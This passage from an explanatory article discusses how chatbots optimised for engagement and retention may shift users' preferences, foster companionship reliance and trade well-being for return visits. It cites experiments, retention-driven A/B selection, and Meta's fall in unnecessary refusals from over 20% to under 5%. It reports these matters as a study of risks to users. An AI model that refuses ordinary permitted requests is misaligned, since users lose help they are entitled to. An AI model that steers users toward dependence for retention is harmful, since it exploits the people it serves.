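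The users who stay may also change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which models learn from people's preferences while influencing those preferences. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) hypothesises that chatbots may strengthen this loop more than social media feeds do, because a chatbot can reword an argument to fit the user's last message. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day experiment with 992 people, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found that several changes in how people interacted with a model came mainly from repeated exposure, not from personalisation. A developer who compares users before and after an update could easily mistake such changes for effects of the new model.

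A held-out group helps to separate lasting improvements from novelty effects. The developer keeps a small random set of users on an old version for several months and compares them with everyone else who joined at the same time. The comparison has to include people who have since left, or it will miss the users a model drove away. If the held-out users come back just as often as the others, the gains in successive one-week tests were probably due to novelty.

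If an app always sends the draft its reward model scores highest, users never see the drafts it underrates, so their feedback can't correct the mistake. Random exploration lets users see some of those drafts. With four drafts, sending a random one 4% of the time gives each at least a 1% chance of being sent. The developer can record these chances and give rarely sent drafts more weight in training. Jiang and colleagues suggest randomly varying the model's instructions, for example on tone, length or emojis. A Q-function trained on such data needs correction because the deployed policy didn't choose those replies in the usual way. Both methods will give some users worse replies.

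*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* points out that releasing only versions that pass a retention test selects for retention, even if no reward measures it. The post also notes that this selection is weak, since each test supplies only one yes-or-no decision. A reward model trained on retention would select for it far more strongly, because it scores every reply during training.

### Whether engagement is good for users

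People often return to things that help them, and some of Meta's engagement gains came with improvements that users would probably welcome. Across the 15 versions, unnecessary refusals in user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%. In a separate test with mildly adversarial annotators, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. A user who wants Orla to stay in character benefits from this second improvement regardless of how often they open the app.

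Kirk and colleagues found a clearer difference between how much people liked a model and how much it benefited them. Participants rated the warm versions as more engaging and likeable than the cool ones, but no more helpful. The warm versions also made people 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. People who chatted for four weeks had no discernible improvement in psychological or social health compared with those who had a single conversation. The participants were a cross-section of UK adults assigned to chat, so the trial may have missed benefits to lonely people who seek out a companion.

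*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed Character.AI users and found that those who chatted more intensively had higher well-being overall, but those who used it for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they chatted intensively. Unhappy people may simply be more likely to use it for company. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed existing users over time and linked sustained companionship use to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Heavier use at the start predicted more companionship use later, but early companionship use did not predict heavier use later. The study did not assign use at random, so these links may not be causal. If heavier use does lead to companionship use, making Orla more engaging could also lead more people to rely on her for company.

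An app's logs can't settle this because they don't record how Mara feels or whether she told her brother about the test, but asking users directly can help. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, a study of recommender systems, notes that surveys contain information that engagement data lack, and that a model can estimate answers for the many people who don't respond. A developer could survey a random sample from both groups in an A/B test some weeks later, including people who had stopped using the app, and reject a version that raised engagement but left users worse off.
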